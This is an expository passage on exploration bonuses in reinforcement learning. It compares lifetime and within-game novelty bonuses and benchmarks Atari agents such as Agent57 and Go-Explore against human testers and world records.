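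A lifetime novelty bonus can still work on new levels if it counts things that keep their value from one level to the next. The test game prints messages, such as one saying that there is a key here. When the researchers manually set the bonus to count messages instead of squares, the agent earned 0.99 in the lava rooms, even with a new map every game. A message that a door has opened signals progress on every map, while reaching a particular position does so only on some.

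Montezuma's Revenge is one fixed world. In a further test by Henaff and colleagues, random network distillation did well there, while a purely within-game bonus did poorly. Never Give Up's results in that game agree with this. But Pitfall is a fixed world too, and there success depended on the within-game bonus. Evidently, a lifetime bonus can fail even in a fixed world if it wears off before the agent reaches any treasure.

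The within-game bonus in that test came from *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022), and it needs neither positions nor messages. It compares the description $\phi$ of the current screen with the descriptions $\phi_i$ from earlier in the same game:

$$b = \phi^\top \left[\sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^\top + \lambda I\right]^{-1} \phi$$

The matrix in brackets sums the directions of the earlier descriptions, and the bonus is large when the new description points in a different direction. If every place had its own direction, the bonus would depend only on the number of earlier visits to that place. With four earlier visits and $\lambda = 0.1$, it would be $1/4.1$, or about 0.24.

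Since a designer may not know which kind of novelty a game calls for, Henaff and colleagues also tried multiplying the two bonuses. The product did well in all four of their simple tests. On 16 tasks with generated levels, multiplying the within-game bonus by a lifetime bonus, random network distillation, clearly improved on the within-game bonus alone, while adding the two didn't. They suggest that the lifetime bonus shrinks during training until it adds little to a sum, but that in a product it still changes the relative sizes of the rewards. Never Give Up had also multiplied its two bonuses, and this general design carried over better than its measure of within-game novelty, which worked poorly on these tasks.

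### Better than which human?

Claims that agents are superhuman at Atari games rest on comparisons with a human tester's scores. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call this tester a beginner and propose comparing agents with the world record instead. An agent's share of the record is its score on a scale where random play is 0 and the record is 100 per cent.

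For the two games, with the records as they stood in July 2019, this gives:

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Share of record | Pitfall | Share of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 4,753 | 0.4% | 6,464 | 5.9% |
| Agent57 | 9,352 | 0.8% | 18,756 | 16.6% |
| Go-Explore (2020), no domain knowledge | 43,791 | 3.6% | 6,954 | 6.3% |
| Go-Explore (2020), with domain knowledge | 1,731,645 | 142% | 102,571 | 90% |
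| World record | 1,219,200 | 100% | 114,000 | 100% |

Agent57 scored twice as much as the tester in Montezuma's Revenge but less than a hundredth of the record. The tester is weak in most other games too. In the median game, the record is 44 times as far above random play as the tester's score. Rainbow's median score is 223 per cent when the tester's score counts as 100 per cent, but 4.2 per cent when the record does. That fell to 2.6 per cent when Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with sticky actions and without a signal for lost lives. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) also argues for comparing agents with records, and rejects the claim that passing the tester in all 57 games made agents superhuman.

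The human record is a fair standard for agents in Pitfall because it is a perfect score. Ecoffet and colleagues give 112,000 as the most points an agent can earn, and adding the 2,000 Harry starts with gives the record of 114,000. The record is less useful in Montezuma's Revenge, where it amounts to almost a hundred levels, nearly all of them repeats of the third. It mostly measures how long a person can play without a fatal mistake. An agent that finished the first three levels every time would have shown nearly everything the game can test, but its score would still be far below the record.

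Time limits make this worse. Most papers stopped a game after 30 minutes, while people set their records over several hours. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend removing the limit and ending a game only when five minutes pass without a reward.

They found several reasons why agents do so badly against the records, and these resemble the rival explanations for Montezuma's Revenge. In Bowling, the cause is reward clipping. Ten strikes in a row bring one large reward of 300, which clipping turns into 1, so the agent learns to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. In Kangaroo, the agent collects easy points on the first level and never explores further. In River Raid, the agent lacks knowledge that human players have. Shooting a fuel tank earns points immediately, while flying over it refuels the plane. The agent shoots the tanks and soon runs out of fuel. Each of the three explanations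 therefore applies beyond Montezuma's Revenge, but which one applies varies from game to game.

### Success outside the pyramid

The best evidence that some methods carry over to other games is Agent57. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues used this one algorithm to beat the human tester's score in all 57 games, which no method fitted only to Montezuma's Revenge could have done. Agent57 can also limit the harm that bonuses did in easy games, because its controller chooses between exploratory and score-seeking policies by the points they bring. If the bonus doesn't help in Chopper Command, the controller can mostly choose score-seeking policies.

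Agent57 needed a great deal of practice to achieve this generality. Kapturowski and colleagues list its scores after 1 billion frames and after 90 billion, which is about 48 years of play. In Alien, its score rose from 3,094, less than half the tester's, to 252,890, slightly above the world record. In Asterix, it rose from 2,778 to 763,477. Ecoffet and colleagues object that Agent57 faced easier conditions, without sticky actions.

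Go-Explore players beat the human tester in all eleven games they were trained for, including all seven in the first table of this section. They were trained with sticky actions and without domain knowledge. In Private Eye they averaged 95,756, against 69,571 for the tester and 26,039 for Rainbow with epsilon-greedy. In Solaris they averaged 19,671, against 12,326 for the tester and 1,793 for Rainbow. The comparison with Rainbow isn't fair, because Go-Explore trained for much longer and could load saved states. Still, in several games where bonuses had made no difference, wider search led to far more points.

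Ecoffet and colleagues also ran tests outside Atari, using a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the right one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. Roboticists often make grasping easier by restricting the arm's movements, but here the program controlled all nine joints over their full range. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. The agent with a count-based bonus also found none. It got a bonus for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, and without a grasp it couldn't get to most other situations.

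Go-Explore's search found routes to all four shelves. In some, the robot set the object down gently, while in others it threw the object in. The agents trained on these routes succeeded in 99 per cent of trials.

The robot experiment reused the idea of an archive but not the finished program. The researchers wrote a new rule for grouping the arm's situations into cells, using knowledge of the task, and the search again loaded saved states, which a physical robot can't do. Raileanu and Rocktäschel also object that Go-Explore assumes an environment that is deterministic or can be reset, with few enough distinct states to tell apart. An archive of places in one maze is of little use if the next game has a different maze.

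### Comparisons from 2025

Later studies have run a wider range of tests, though mostly in small environments. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists gaps in earlier comparisons of bonuses. Several of these comparisons grouped bonuses into families but didn't test them in a common framework. Others tested only bonuses for novelty or surprise, leaving out methods that reward an agent for learning skills. A ranking of bonuses from any one of these studies therefore covers only part of the field.

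*Beyond Noisy-TVs* compares bonuses on handwritten digits, in a three-dimensional maze and in Atari games, each with and without added noise. The existing methods did worse when the environment was random, while the paper's own method still performed well. An independent test would be more convincing, but Burda and colleagues had seen a similar weakness in the older methods in their 2018 experiment with a television.

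*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) used grid worlds to compare agents that seek information with agents that seek control over their surroundings. How well each did depended on whether the world was random and whether it contained fatal dangers, and no single motive was best everywhere. That last finding is the part of the sceptical case that has held up best. Ali Taïga and colleagues found the same across Atari games, and Henaff and colleagues across generated levels, using different learners and bonuses.

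*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) found that people still explored better than agents in Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters in a generated world. Adults with at most 20 minutes of play beat the agents on every measure, including the share of possible achievements they unlocked and how far they branched out or built on what they had already done. The researchers take this as a sign that better-designed bonuses could still improve exploration. But an adult who sees a tree or a cow can already guess what it is good for, so some of the adults' lead probably comes from knowledge that no exploration bonus supplies.
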